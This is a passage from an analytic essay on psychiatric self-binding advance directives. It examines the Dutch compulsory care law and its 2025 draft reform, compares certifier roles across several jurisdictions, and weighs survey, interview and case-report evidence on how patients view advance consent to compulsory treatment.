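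In the article-by-article memorandum, the government seems to want the directive to count for more than this. It argues that people who describe the circumstances in advance have already largely filled in the criteria for compulsory care, and that the prosecutor may not depart from what they wrote. One could read this as settling the question of harm as soon as P's signs appear.

The wording of the draft act supports the opposite reading. The care manager must conclude both that the circumstances described in the directive exist and that the case meets the general criteria, and the psychiatrist must report separately on serious harm. If P is talking fast and planning a journey but the care manager and psychiatrist see only a small risk of harm, he gets no compulsory care, even though the circumstances in which he asked for it have occurred.

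The decision depends heavily on what counts as a considerable risk, and the Act does not give a probability. In the invented example earlier, only 47% of the alarms raised by warning signs alone came from a real episode. Two judges could accept that figure and still disagree about whether the risk was considerable.

The harm criterion protects people from overly loose directives. Suppose the woman with the two signs is well, and her presents and dinners cost no more than she can afford. Under the 2008 rules, the signs alone could have justified her admission. Now the judge should refuse to authorise it, because her behaviour doesn't threaten serious harm. But for P, the criterion may bring back some of the delay that he wanted a directive to prevent.

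### The 2025 draft

Clinicians have rarely used directives under the 2020 Act. In the general memorandum, the government says this is because the Act does not set out the full procedure for turning a directive into an authorisation. To be safe, clinicians apply instead for an ordinary authorisation or a crisis measure (an emergency order from the mayor). When they do rely on the directive, the procedure can take so long that they need a crisis measure anyway. The government recognises that this is what the person was trying to avoid.

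The government's response is a draft evaluation act, *Voorstel van wet* (Internetconsultatie.nl), which it put out to consultation in 2025 after an official evaluation of the 2020 Act. The draft gives directives their own procedure. The government says most of it codifies existing practice, which clinicians call "converting" a directive.

Under the draft, the medical director starts the process after hearing from the care manager, without waiting for the prosecutor to open the case. The independent psychiatrist must report on P's health, on serious harm, and on whether the circumstances described in the directive exist. In the article-by-article memorandum, the government says that the directive's usefulness depends on this last point, and that the psychiatrist has to verify it and give the finding an objective basis. If the circumstances do not match those in the directive, the case goes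 to the ordinary procedure or, in an emergency, to the mayor.

This change would restore the independent finding that the 2008 rules required. It would also give people a reason to describe their signs precisely. A psychiatrist can check whether P has booked a journey or slept three hours a night, but will struggle to verify that he is "not himself".

#### Who may depart from the directive

Neither the medical director nor the prosecutor may depart from the directive's content. Suppose P's directive allows two weeks in hospital and the medical director thinks P needs four. The director cannot change the request, but can attach this finding to the care plan and explain it at the hearing. The government's reason is that P placed special trust in his clinicians when he signed, and that the directive would lose its value if they could easily set its limits aside.

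The judge may add or substitute other forms of compulsory care, but only with "great restraint". The government suggests a judge might do so to solve an obvious practical problem that comes up at the hearing, or to avoid discarding the directive altogether. In its advice on the draft, *Advies wetsvoorstel Evaluatiewet Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg en Wet zorg en dwang* (Raad voor de rechtspraak, 2025), the Council for the Judiciary asks what "great restraint" means and cites no court decision on the point. The Council also asks whether a directive stays in force after a judge grants an authorisation based on it, and whether the directive takes effect again when that authorisation lapses.

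Patients can record their wishes about care on a care card. If P has one, the draft requires the medical director to let him update it during the preparation if possible. The Council also asks what happens if the updated card conflicts with the directive. This could easily happen, because P might be in the early stages of mania when he updates the card and might use it to refuse everything he agreed to when well. The government says only that the update should not endanger a quick authorisation, which leaves the conflict unresolved.

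#### Disputes that need an expert

In an ordinary case, the judge can order an expert inquiry, but the draft removes that power from the directive procedure. The government reasons that if someone disputes a directive so seriously that they ask for further inquiry, the directive is no longer a proper basis for an authorisation, and the ordinary procedure should follow.

This protects someone who is well and has a good explanation for her behaviour. But P expects to object when he is ill, and he will have a lawyer. If a request for an expert is enough to take the case out of the fast procedure, the directive could fail in the situation he wrote it for. A new preparation period of up to four weeks would follow, during which his clinicians could treat him against his will only under a crisis measure. The draft would work better for P if the judge could first decide whether the dispute needed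 an expert.

#### Temporary care

The most important new power would let the care manager start compulsory care before the judge had ruled. The care manager could do so once the prosecutor had filed the petition, provided that the circumstances specified in the directive existed and the case met the general criteria. Care would be limited to forms that appeared in both the directive and the proposal to the court. The care manager would have to give written reasons, and P could complain.

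Temporary care would end when the judge ruled, or after three working days at most, not counting the day the court received the petition. If the petition arrived on a Thursday, care could therefore continue until Tuesday. The government accepts that care would start before the judge had decided, but considers this justified because P shaped the proposed care himself, and because his care manager, the medical director and the prosecutor will all have examined the case by then. The Council for the Judiciary welcomes the power, which it thinks would make directives more useful.

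It should help, but only at the end of the process. The judge's stage, at three working days, is already the shortest and the only one with a fixed limit in the draft. The draft replaces the ordinary four-week limit on the prosecutor's decision with a duty to decide "as soon as possible", and it sets no deadline for the psychiatrist or the medical director. If the psychiatrist can't see P for ten days, his care manager has no power under the directive to treat him in that time.

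The government's explanation is confusing about when temporary care can start. Its comments on Article 4:12 expect the care manager to consider temporary care when concluding that the directive's circumstances exist, and to report both to the medical director together. The medical director would then start preparing the case. But the prosecutor cannot have filed a petition by then, and Article 4:11 requires one before temporary care can start. The government seems to intend the later start, after the petition, since it elsewhere defends this as ensuring that officials have studied the file first.

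An earlier start would fit P's purpose better. For example, the law could allow temporary care as soon as the independent psychiatrist had confirmed the circumstances, and require the prosecutor to file within a day or two. P would then lose his liberty on clinicians' judgment alone, but only briefly, and one of them would be independent of the institution. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often such psychiatrists are wrong in the first days of an episode, which the capacity studies described earlier cannot show.

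### Who tests capacity

The draft does not list loss of capacity among the things that the psychiatrist or the judge must establish before a directive takes effect. Incapacity appears instead as an exception to one of the Act's general principles, under which clinicians are to honour a person's wishes about compulsory care. Certain dangers are also exceptions. In the article-by-article memorandum, the government writes that the directive should normally apply if the person resists and it can be established that they cannot reasonably judge their interests. The memorandum does not make clear who should establish this in a directive case.

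For compulsory care in general, the government suggests that a judge can settle a dispute about capacity by using the file, asking the care provider at the hearing or appointing an expert. The Council for the Judiciary objects that assessing capacity is outside a judge's domain, because judges are not doctors. The Council says that if the psychiatrist's statement does not cover capacity, the court needs a statement from an independent doctor or clinical psychologist, and must adjourn if necessary. It cites a Supreme Court ruling of 4 February 2022 as an example.

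The Council would prefer judges not to consider capacity when they grant an authorisation. An authorisation covers a long period, during which capacity may fluctuate. Several weeks have usually passed between the psychiatrist's statement and the hearing, and there may be no clinician at the hearing to explain the statement. The Council thinks it is enough to test capacity later, when clinicians decide to use a form of compulsory care.

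This is sensible for an authorisation that might last for months and that clinicians might never use, but less convincing for a directive, which concerns a single episode and care that is about to begin. The later test also has a gap, because the relevant provision, Article 8:9(4), excludes decisions to admit someone, and admission is what many people with a directive will resist most. The Council points out this exclusion and asks the government to explain it.

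A judge deciding whether to extend a crisis measure cannot appoint an expert. The Council says that if nobody can establish whether the person has capacity in such a case, the judge will have to refuse the extension. The draft would put judges in the same position in directive cases, which the Council does not discuss. They would have to rule within three working days and could not order an expert inquiry, and the psychiatrist's statement might not cover capacity.

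The simplest remedy would be to require the independent psychiatrist to assess capacity during the same examination. The judge would then review an expert's finding instead of having to make a medical one. P might still dispute the result, but the court would have recent evidence of his capacity without anyone having to arrange another appointment. The psychiatrist would also have the directive to hand, which describes how P thinks and behaves when he is well.

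### Does the process need a prosecutor?

The government's explanation of the original bill, published by Officiële bekendmakingen, proposed that a commission take over the prosecutor's task of petitioning the court. The government argued that a commission would be better equipped to prepare careful advice for the judge. The change would also have freed the treating psychiatrist from a double role at the hearing. However, the Act that took effect in 2020 left the task with the prosecutor.

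The argument for a better-equipped petitioner seems especially strong for directives. Under the draft, the prosecutor decides only whether the case meets the general criteria for compulsory care, relying mainly on the medical director's findings. The prosecutor can add police and criminal records, which may matter if P has threatened someone, but these are unlikely to show whether his current behaviour matches the signs in his directive.

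The draft would also make a prosecutor's refusal harder to challenge. In the ordinary procedure, an applicant with a supportive statement from a psychiatrist can compel the prosecutor to file. The draft does not apply this rule to directives, so after a refusal P's clinicians would apparently have to start again with an ordinary application.

A separate petitioner between the clinicians and the court is still useful, because the care manager does not have to argue for P's detention and then treat him. The government also relies on the prosecutor's legal assessment to justify starting temporary care before the judge has ruled. The 2008 rules kept that assessment but required the prosecutor to apply unless the request was plainly unfounded. Reviving that rule would leave reasonable disagreements about P's condition to the judge.

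## Who decides under other laws and proposals

Few other laws involve as many people as the Dutch law, with its clinicians, prosecutor and judge. In Washington State, staff at the admitting hospital can act on a directive without asking a court first. In Virginia, a person can choose in advance to have one clinician decide on admission instead of two. Ontario gives much of the initiative to someone the person has appointed. Unusually, all three allow a directive to override a later refusal.

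### Laws that bind the person who signs

*An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy* (Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven jurisdictions, nine of which have legal provisions for psychiatric advance directives. It ranks the nine by legal force, but a directive can have force in two ways. It can bind clinicians, usually by making them respect a refusal, or it can bind the person who wrote it to an earlier consent. The paper names the Netherlands and Washington as places where directives bind the person who wrote them. Virginia also offers this option, but it ranks in the middle because clinicians there can override a directive to give emergency treatment.

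Germany is at the strong end of the ranking, but its law would not help P. German clinicians must respect a valid advance refusal even when the patient is hospitalized involuntarily, so they have sometimes had to detain people as a danger to others without treating their illness. But Scholten and colleagues explain that nobody can use a directive to order their own involuntary treatment, because any treatment against a person's current wishes must meet the statutory criteria. Dutch law, by contrast, provides for advance consent to compulsory care, but *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* notes that clinicians can override an advance refusal if the person meets the criteria for such care.

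**Washington.** The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 71.32.140 Refusal of admission to inpatient treatment* covers people who consented in advance to "voluntary admission", gave up the power to revoke the directive during "any period of incapacity", and then refuse to go in. Before they can be admitted, a physician, physician assistant or psychiatric nurse practitioner on the hospital's staff must evaluate them and, together with a second professional, find that they lack capacity. Anyone who still objects can ask a court to order their release, so a judge becomes involved only after admission, if at all. The 2018 text of a related section, Justia's *RCW 71.32.050 Execution of directive* (2018), let people consent to up to fourteen days in hospital.

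P would recognise the Washington State Legislature's findings that people may miss out on treatment while their capacity is unclear, and that early treatment may stop them becoming so ill that they need involuntary treatment. People who make a directive in Washington set the conditions that bring it into force. Gloeckler and colleagues report that these need not include loss of capacity, so P could apparently set the early trigger he wants. But the waiver of revocation covers only periods of incapacity. If P arrived at a Washington hospital talking fast but still capable, his directive could be in force and he could still cancel it.

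A directive that binds P does not guarantee him treatment either. The Chronicle, a regional newspaper, reports that a Washington directive can't secure a bed in a full hospital.

In **Virginia**, a person can consent in advance to treatment over their own later objection, if they lack capacity when they object. When the person makes the directive, a health care provider must certify that they understand what they are agreeing to. Later, the attending clinician must find that the person lacks capacity, and a second doctor or a clinical psychologist must examine them and confirm it. But for admission to a psychiatric hospital, the directive can specify that one clinician's finding is enough. P might well choose this option because delay has harmed her so much. Someone more worried that a doctor would mistake ordinary behavior, such as Christmas shopping, for mania could keep the requirement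 for two findings.

Section 50 of Ontario's Substitute Decisions Act, 1992 lets a person use a power of attorney for personal care to authorise their attorney, usually a relative or friend and not a lawyer, to use necessary and reasonable force on them. The attorney can use it to get the person's capacity assessed, to take them to a place of treatment, and to have them admitted and kept there. These clauses take effect only if an assessor has confirmed, within 30 days of signing, that the person understood them. The person can revoke the document only if a new assessment finds them capable.

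This gives a trusted person more power than the other laws do, although the attorney still needs a finding of incapacity before consenting to treatment. The person who granted the power of attorney can waive the right to ask a tribunal, the Consent and Capacity Board, to review that finding. The waiver saves time if the finding is right, but it also removes the most obvious way to correct a wrong one.

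### Laws that leave refusal to the ordinary rules

India's Mental Healthcare Act 2017 imposes many of the formalities of a self-binding law, but Gloeckler and colleagues do not count India among the places where people can bind themselves. They point out that the law gives others clear ways to override a directive. A clinician must certify the person's capacity when they write the directive, and the person must register it with a Mental Health Review Board. It takes effect only after an assessment confirms that they have lost capacity. To change it, they must write a new one at least three months after the last. The wait therefore restricts people who want to change their instructions, but the law still does not give P the early treatment he is asking for. Gloeckler and colleagues question whether the wait is justified, since Indian law has no such wait for directives about physical illness.

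In England and Wales, P can only try to influence an ordinary assessment. Scholten and colleagues explain that even if he had asked in writing for early admission, two doctors and a specialist social worker would have to agree that he needed to be in hospital, and they would use his document only as evidence.

The Mental Health Act 2025 does not change this. It gives a statutory basis to advance choice documents, in which people record their wishes about future mental health care, and requires health bodies to arrange help for people who want to make one. Such a document cannot authorise admission against a later refusal. The Act also makes the prospect of serious harm part of the criteria for detention, so, as under Dutch law, it would help P to record what followed his early signs in previous episodes, but the assessors could still decide to wait after reading it.

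### Comparing the certifiers

These laws draw on five possible certifiers, and none of the five is best on every count.

| Certifier | Knowledge of the person | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating clinician | Good, if they have seen the person both well and ill | Limited, because they also plan the treatment | Often the same day | Professional duties, records and complaints |
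| Independent clinician | One examination and the file | High, unless the file decides the matter for them | Depends on finding an appointment | The same, plus a written finding that others can check |
| Relative or other trusted person | Often the best, especially of everyday habits | Varies, because they live with the consequences | Immediate | Very little, unless the law adds some |
| Court or tribunal | The file and a short hearing | High | Usually days or weeks | Reasons and usually an appeal |
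| The person, through criteria fixed in advance | Excellent on past episodes, none on the present one | Free of other people's interests if nobody pressed them when they wrote the criteria | Immediate, once somebody finds the criteria met | None at the time, but they can revise the criteria later |

The treating clinician's advantage depends on continuity of care. Van Melle and Scholten (2023) interviewed Dutch patients and clinicians with experience of directives, and heard about a woman whose directive asked for medication immediately on admission. Her outpatient team did not tell the ward about the directive for a week, so the hospital clinicians knew less about her wishes than a relative with a copy would have.

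Relatives are also well placed to notice a change. The Ruhr University Bochum (2023) gave the example of a directive triggered when a partner or friend notices the person's behaviour. Scholten and colleagues would give this trusted person a larger role, including judging whether the directive's circumstances have arisen and initiating admission. But they also report a concern, raised about the drafting of directives, that relatives and patients can have conflicting interests. The same conflict can arise when a directive is used, since a son who expects to inherit his mother's savings, for example, has a reason to see her generosity as a symptom.

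By setting specific criteria in advance, a person can limit the certifier's discretion and how much the son's opinion matters, but can't take the certifier's place. One patient told van Melle and Scholten that her directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and that it was hard to tell when this became hypomania. Hours of sleep are easier to check, but somebody still has to establish them, and a criterion based on them would not cover an episode in which she slept normally.

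Courts do better on accountability than on knowledge. A judge who has never met P can still ask what the signs were, who saw them and whether there is another explanation, and P's lawyer can challenge the answers. So a judge seems better suited to checking another certifier's evidence than to recognising mania. The Dutch Council for the Judiciary makes a similar point when it objects to judges assessing capacity.

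Most of this accountability also covers false triggers but not missed ones. If clinicians admit a patient who is well, the patient can complain, ask for a hearing or go to court. But a patient they send home while ill has no wish to complain until he recovers, and by then the damage has happened. To make certifiers take missed triggers as seriously as false ones, a law could require them to give written reasons when they decline to activate a directive, and let a trusted person demand a second opinion.

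### A judge within 24 hours

In 2021, Scholten, van Melle and Widdershoven proposed a special procedure for the Netherlands in *Self-binding directives under the new Dutch Law on Compulsory Mental Health Care*. As van Melle and Scholten summarise it, the patient's trusted person and treating psychiatrist jointly ask for the directive to take effect. A judge then hears the patient and grants or refuses compulsory care within 24 hours. Van Melle and Scholten suggest that other countries could adopt the procedure.

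The proposal combines three of the certifiers in the table. The trusted person and the psychiatrist have knowledge that the judge lacks, but they may not be independent, as the judge is. The summary mentions no independent psychiatrist, which must account for much of the time saved, since Scholten and colleagues say the existing procedure can take over four weeks. But the judge then has medical evidence only from a clinician who wants the application to succeed, and may have nobody else to ask if there is doubt that P has lost capacity.

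#### When the relapse is fast

A psychiatrist told van Melle and Scholten that some patients go from "zero to one hundred" so quickly that a directive is useless and clinicians still need a crisis measure. The new procedure would help with a relapse that develops over several days, but probably not with one that develops overnight, for which the crisis measure is still quicker. In *You have had a crisis measure imposed*, the Dutch Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport tells patients that the mayor needs several hours to gather the information for a decision, and that clinicians may give compulsory care before then if the situation requires it.

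The 24 hours also don't include the time before the application. P's daughter has to notice that he is talking fast, reach his psychiatrist and persuade the psychiatrist to see him, and then she and the psychiatrist have to apply. If these steps take four days, P waits five. The judge must also hear P, who may already have left on the journey that was one of his warning signs.

Van Melle and Scholten argue that authorisation should take less time than people take, on average, to relapse. This standard is too lenient because a few slow relapses can raise the mean a lot. If three patients deteriorate over one, three and fourteen days, the mean is six days. A five-day procedure would meet the standard but come too late for two of them. A better standard would base the deadline on the share of relapses the procedure should catch, and count from the first report rather than the application.

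Courts would also have to meet the deadline. A nurse practitioner told van Melle and Scholten about a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that it was time to act. Authorisation should have been possible within three days, but it did not come. A 24-hour limit would require judges on duty at weekends, and the law would have to specify what happens if none is available.

#### When the two applicants disagree

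A joint application gives each applicant a veto. This protects the mother with savings, because her son can't start the procedure without her psychiatrist. But it would not have helped another patient van Melle and Scholten interviewed. Her sister, who had seen an earlier episode, rang the clinical team to warn them that things were going badly. They replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong. Within a few weeks, it was clear that the sister was right. Under the proposal, the team's psychiatrist could have declined to apply, and the sister would have had no other way to start the procedure.

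The veto makes more sense when the psychiatrist wants to act and the relative doesn't. The relative may know an innocent explanation, for example that P is booking flights because his daughter is getting married abroad. But the relative may also refuse for a bad reason, such as fear of what P will say to them afterwards. Gergel and Owen worry that a manic patient may fixate on their proxy, and this worry applies equally to someone who has to sign an application for the patient's detention.

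One solution would be to let either of them apply alone, but to require an examination by an independent psychiatrist whenever one does. Applications on which both agree would keep the 24-hour limit, and disputed ones might take two or three days. The sister's warning would then have led to an examination by somebody who had not already decided that nothing was wrong. Some examinations would be unnecessary, but they would harm a well person much less than an unnecessary admission.

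#### When there is no trusted person

P has two adult children who know his signs, but many people have nobody like that. Scholten and colleagues say people want directives partly to prevent damage to their personal relationships, so those whom past episodes have hurt most may also be the least likely to have someone who can apply. If the law required a trusted person, people without one could not use the procedure.

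The psychiatrist could apply alone, but then the judge would hear only one account of the facts. A better substitute might be a peer support worker, someone with experience of mental illness whom a service employs to help others. Scholten and colleagues suggest one as a neutral party during drafting. A peer support worker who had helped P write his directive would understand what he meant by it, and so could judge whether an alarm was justified. But they would be less good at raising one, because they would see him perhaps once a fortnight, while a daughter might ring every evening. People without close relatives would need regular contact with someone during well periods, or signs that a nurse could check by telephone, such as hours slept.

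A patient who has a trusted person should still name a second, because the first may be on holiday or may have fallen out with the patient in the first days of the episode.

### More certifiers or earlier action

Requiring each extra certifier to agree before care begins can prevent false triggers, but it also delays care and leads to more missed episodes. The order of the checks also matters. Under Dutch law, a judge decides before admission, whereas in Washington a court may review the admission afterwards.

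The invented example from earlier roughly illustrates the difference. The warning signs alone produced ten false triggers in ten years, and an independent assessment stopped nine of them. If each false trigger that got through meant six weeks in hospital, an assessment before admission would leave the woman wrongly detained for 42 days. If the assessment came five days after admission, she would be wrongly detained for 87 days. That is five days for each of the nine mistakes the assessor caught, plus 42 for the one the assessor missed. But treatment would start five days earlier in every real episode. If the assessment came within one day of admission, as the 24-hour proposal suggests is possible for a judge, the total would fall to 51 days.

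So a quick review after admission could protect most of the liberty that a slow check beforehand protects. But the total doesn't show that the woman would be wrongly admitted ten times instead of once. Even one night in hospital might make her lose her job or frighten her children, and after the second mistake she might well cancel the directive. P might accept that risk to get treatment sooner. Other legislatures therefore have good reason to copy Virginia and let people decide, while they are well, how many clinicians must agree before admission. A prompt independent review after admission should be mandatory, because someone who chose a single certifier will need it most if that certifier is wrong.

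## What people who use or would use directives report

Most people with bipolar disorder who have answered researchers' questions about self-binding directives like the idea. Few have one, and even in the Netherlands clinicians rarely give compulsory care on the basis of one. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people imagining what having a directive would be like, and the rest from a few people who have one and one published case that covers drafting, detention and recovery.

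### People who have a directive

Van Melle and Scholten interviewed seven Dutch users of mental health services, thirteen professionals and one policy expert between February 2020 and October 2021. All seven users had a directive, some for less than a year and one for 13 years. The researchers did not require that the directives had ever been put into force.

The users mainly valued having a say in what would happen to them. One had ruled out a particular institution because they knew too many people there. Another said having their own plan made them feel "less small" than a measure imposed for lack of insight did. A psychologist described a woman who asked for medication as soon as possible, because waiting could double her stay. In some cases there is no refusal to override. The policy expert said that for some people the document alone was enough, because it gave them the peace of mind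 to continue treatment as outpatients.

One benefit that participants described may no longer exist. A psychiatrist said that a patient's directive allowed compulsory care before the patient met the legal criterion of serious harm. The 2008 rules did allow this, but the 2020 Act does not. The psychiatrist may have been thinking of the old rules or expecting judges to treat the directive as evidence of risk. If clinicians misunderstand the law, some of their patients are relying on early compulsory care that a court would refuse to authorize.

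The problems with triggers that participants reported were mostly failures to act in time, as when the sister's warning was dismissed. One exception was a user who was unsure when excitement became hypomania. Van Melle and Scholten report no case in which a directive put a well person in hospital.

That is somewhat reassuring, but their recruitment method would probably have missed such a case. They approached psychiatrists experienced with directives, who referred them to colleagues, and these professionals passed the invitation to their patients. Someone hospitalised by mistake under a directive might well have cancelled it and stopped seeing the psychiatrist who would have passed on the invitation. Three of the seven users also worked as peer experts in mental health institutions, which may have made them more sympathetic to the system.

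Van Melle and Scholten acknowledge this selection but still suggest that concerns about increased coercion, changes of mind and expired consent do not apply in practice, because participants did not raise them. Seven users can't support that conclusion. Premature admission did come up as a concern in two Dutch interview studies that predate the 2008 rules and did not require participants to have a directive. Experience with directives may remove this worry, or people who have the worry may never sign one.

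A directive can also be impossible to follow. One user had asked for biperiden instead of antipsychotic medication during psychotic episodes. His doctors didn't give it to him because it relieves side effects of antipsychotics but does not treat psychosis. He thought they were saving money, and said that after twenty years he was "done with them". Whoever helped him write the directive should have told him that no doctor would follow this instruction, instead of including it and leaving other clinicians to break the promise.

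### People who imagine having one

The largest study is a British survey from late 2017. The charity Bipolar UK emailed 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed the questionnaire. Of these, 77% thought a "self-binding statement" was definitely or probably a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against.

Van Melle and Scholten cite a lower figure from the same survey, 69%, as the share in favour of having a self-binding clause. But *Why have I not been told about this?*, which first reported the survey, defines the 69% as the share who both liked the idea and wanted to work with a psychiatrist or GP on a plan. The researchers combined the two answers because Gergel and Owen's model requires both, and they warn that the result is not a direct endorsement of self-binding directives.

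The 77% who said yes were not quite endorsing compulsory treatment either. They were asked whether it is a good idea for a person to want their advance care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". The question did not mention hospital or force, and a plan can refuse treatment as well as request it. One in five respondents thought a plan should refuse all medication, and the researchers found no association between this view and interest in self-binding. Some people who said yes may therefore have wanted to hold their doctors to a refusal of treatment. Respondents were also told at the start of the question that some people think such a statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged them to agree.

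Gergel and colleagues also analysed the reasons that 565 of the respondents gave in their own words. Of these respondents, 82% were in favour, 7% ambivalent and 12% against. They were already counted in the survey that produced the 77%, so the 82% does not independently confirm it. The share in favour is higher mainly because neutral respondents were less likely to explain their views. The analysis includes 31% of them, compared with 64% of supporters and 72% of opponents.

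The table shows how often each reason appeared. Many people gave more than one.

| Reason or concern | In favour (463 people) | Ambivalent (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Thinking during illness can still be valid | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical benefits, such as getting treatment | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| More autonomy or empowerment | 8% | 3% | 0% |
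| Practical harms, such as unsuitable instructions | 2% | 22% | 9% |
| Loss of rights or self-respect | <1% | 19% | 40% |
| Problems with drafting or using the document | 14% | 97% | 51% |

Supporters wrote mostly about how their thinking changed. Only eight people explicitly mentioned reducing the risk of suicide, although one supporter said they often came out of an episode extraordinarily grateful to be alive. Another, who had given staff permission to detain them, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

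The 12% who were opposed gave different reasons, and not all of them objected to coercion. One enjoyed being manic, found it productive, did not want it treated, and expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." A third feared being bound forever by a document while living with a controlling family. But most of those who worried about practical harms wanted clinicians to have more freedom. One of them trusted doctors to treat the symptoms in front of them and did not want "some guess made the previous year" to get in the way.

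Only twelve of the 565 respondents worried about how to confirm that a person had lost capacity before the directive took effect. Gergel and colleagues take this as a sign of widespread confidence that a severe episode clearly impairs decision-making. That may be true of severe episodes, but the question was about someone already ill, so respondents had little reason to think about the first few days of an episode. They were also remembering past episodes, whose beginnings are much easier to identify afterwards. The Dutch user who was unsure about hypomania, by contrast, had an actual directive that specified a trigger. The survey is therefore much better evidence about whether people accept the override than about whether they would trust a certifier.

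The response rate was 5.6%, counting carers who filled in a parallel questionnaire, so people already interested in planning ahead were probably more likely to respond. Respondents were also more likely to be white, female and university-educated than people with bipolar disorder in Britain generally. The third who had experienced compulsory treatment were somewhat more likely than the others to be among the 69%, but this link was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

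Trust in health professionals had a stronger association. Compared with people who had this trust, those who lacked it had less than half the odds of being among the 69%. Some of this link comes from the measure, which counted only people willing to write a plan with a doctor. The link still matters for policy, because a statute that requires a clinician to co-author every directive will mainly attract people who already trust their clinicians.

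### Agreement across three countries

A comparison of stakeholder research in Germany, the Netherlands and England found a great deal of overlap. Ruhr University Bochum reports that respondents thought the advantages of self-binding directives outweighed the disadvantages, although only the Netherlands uses them among the three countries. The German study, *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, consisted of 17 interviews and a focus group of five researchers. Unlike the Dutch study of enforceable directives, it included family members, who are often the first to notice an episode.

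The comparison adds less than a fourth study would, because the research teams compared and interpreted their own findings. Van Melle and Scholten think the agreement between people with and without directives suggests that the expected benefits appear in practice, but they want more research before saying so definitely. The agreement may also have arisen because the clinicians who helped the Dutch users write their directives taught them what benefits to expect.

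Concerns differed by country. German professionals, who must respect a valid advance refusal, worried more that detailed instructions would limit their treatment options. Concerns about finding a hospital bed were more prominent in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, which had 0.79 and 0.34 psychiatric beds per 1,000 people in 2021, compared with 1.30 in Germany. An English patient who likes the idea of early admission may not be able to get a bed.

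### Why so few people have one

Van Melle and Scholten describe Dutch completion rates as very low, and despite great effort they could recruit only seven users. Four of their thirteen professionals had drafted just one directive each.

Participants most often attributed the low use of directives to a lack of awareness. One user with a recent directive said that staff had presented it as something new, and was shocked to learn how long it had been possible. Others mentioned the work of drafting a directive, patients' limited insight into their illness, and the slow legal procedure. These causes reinforce one another, because clinicians who expect a directive to fail in court don't offer to write one, and courts therefore get little practice with them. Some participants thought the 2020 Act was encouraging more directives, but others worried that professionals would see no advantage over the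 simpler care card.

Drafting does not have to take very long. In a London pilot project, completing an advance document that could include a self-binding clause took an average of 38 minutes with a facilitator and 78 minutes with a clinician. A Dutch directive would take longer because of its extra formalities.

Low uptake could also mean that people are more willing to endorse directives in a survey than to make one. In the British survey, 88% wanted to make an advance plan if their mental health team supported them, but only 36% had ever written down their wishes for a future illness or told anyone about them, though doing so requires no statute or court. Lack of help probably explains some of this gap, since 70% wanted a psychiatrist involved and only 14% of those with a plan had worked with one. A faster Dutch procedure would remove one good reason for not signing, but it would probably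 not raise uptake much unless someone also offered to help patients write the document.

### One directive from drafting to recovery

The London pilot also produced the first published case report of someone using a self-binding directive. *Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) describes "Jessica", a widowed mother of two in her fifties with bipolar disorder and four previous admissions. She was about to start a new job and did not want to lose it to mania. When asked what staff should do if she later contradicted her document, she said they should follow the plan she wrote when well, because "that's me being my best friend".

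When Jessica first met with her psychiatrist to draft her directive, she had the basic capacity to decide, but she was depressed and struggled to imagine recovering, so the team postponed the meeting. Once she had improved, she finished the directive, which included a note about her recovery and a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity. Her signs of mania were heavy spending, sleeplessness, excess energy and inviting "random people" into her life.

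When she later relapsed, Jessica at first endorsed the document and was willing to plan her care with professionals. As her mania worsened, she rejected it, arguing that she had written it while depressed and that staff should follow her present wishes. The objection was reasonable and partly true, and an assessor would have found it hard to answer without the note and the capacity assessment. Her clinicians used both to help answer it, and detained her under the Mental Health Act.

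Researchers interviewed her almost a year after the detention, when she had recovered. She again endorsed what she had written when well, and said that in mania "another personality takes over". She wanted clinicians to override her again if necessary, and kept the self-binding part of the document. The assessment had frightened her, partly because so many people came into her home. She therefore added a request that staff call the police only if they had to.

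Jessica asked for the override, resisted it, and approved of it afterwards. Her case is valuable because the surveys and interviews do not follow anyone through this sequence. But we can learn little from her case about early triggers, because her document said she needed to be in hospital when "psychotically manic", which is much later than the point at which P wants clinicians to act.

No one enforced the directive in the Dutch sense either. English law left the decision to the usual assessors, who might have detained her even without the directive. At least 13 professionals dealt with her during the crisis, and only two used the directive to plan her treatment. Both were psychiatrists whose team colleagues had taken part in the project. One said the directive informed how the team worked with her, and that what she had written about the effect on her children helped in deciding whether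 admission was necessary.

Stephenson and colleagues chose the case because it was fairly typical and showed self-binding clearly within the study period. Jessica also wanted to publicise her story, and she approved the final draft. The researchers conclude that the case adds to the evidence that directives are feasible and ethically justifiable. It shows that a directive can work as intended for one person. A report about someone who looked back with anger would be just as useful, but that person is less likely to volunteer.

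### What a trial would have to measure

No trial has compared outcomes for people with and without a self-binding directive, so the claims that early admission shortens illness, saves money or protects families depend on plausible reasoning and on stories like the psychologist's. In the British survey, only 88 respondents had an advance plan that someone had used in a crisis. They were fairly positive about it, and 60% believed they had recovered faster. But most of the plans in the survey were informal, and nobody can observe how fast these respondents would have recovered otherwise.

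Researchers studying ordinary crisis plans often count compulsory admissions and treat fewer as better. That would be a poor measure for directives, which are sometimes meant to bring a compulsory admission forward. Gergel and colleagues make a similar point about advance planning in general. A trial of directives would do better to record the days between the first signs and treatment, total days in hospital, money and relationships lost, and how often a directive led to the detention of someone who was well.

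It would also need many participants. *Why have I not been told about this?* cites a median of one episode every two and a half years in bipolar I, the form with full mania. At that rate, 100 people would have about 40 episodes a year, some of them depressive, and seven users would have about three.

### Does approval after recovery show that the override was right?

Jessica's approval fits what Stephenson and colleagues call the "thank you" theory, which dates from the 1970s. Under this theory, coercion can be justified if a person who needs treatment loses capacity, regains it, and then approves of what happened. They argue that a directive supplies the advance request that the theory previously lacked.

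Many patients approve of their involuntary admission afterwards without having requested it in advance. Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2010), in *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months*, interviewed 2,326 involuntary patients in eleven European countries within a week of admission. After one month, 55% of those who answered thought their admission had been right, and after three months 63% did. So we can't tell from Jessica's approval alone what her directive contributed, because she might also have approved of detention without one.

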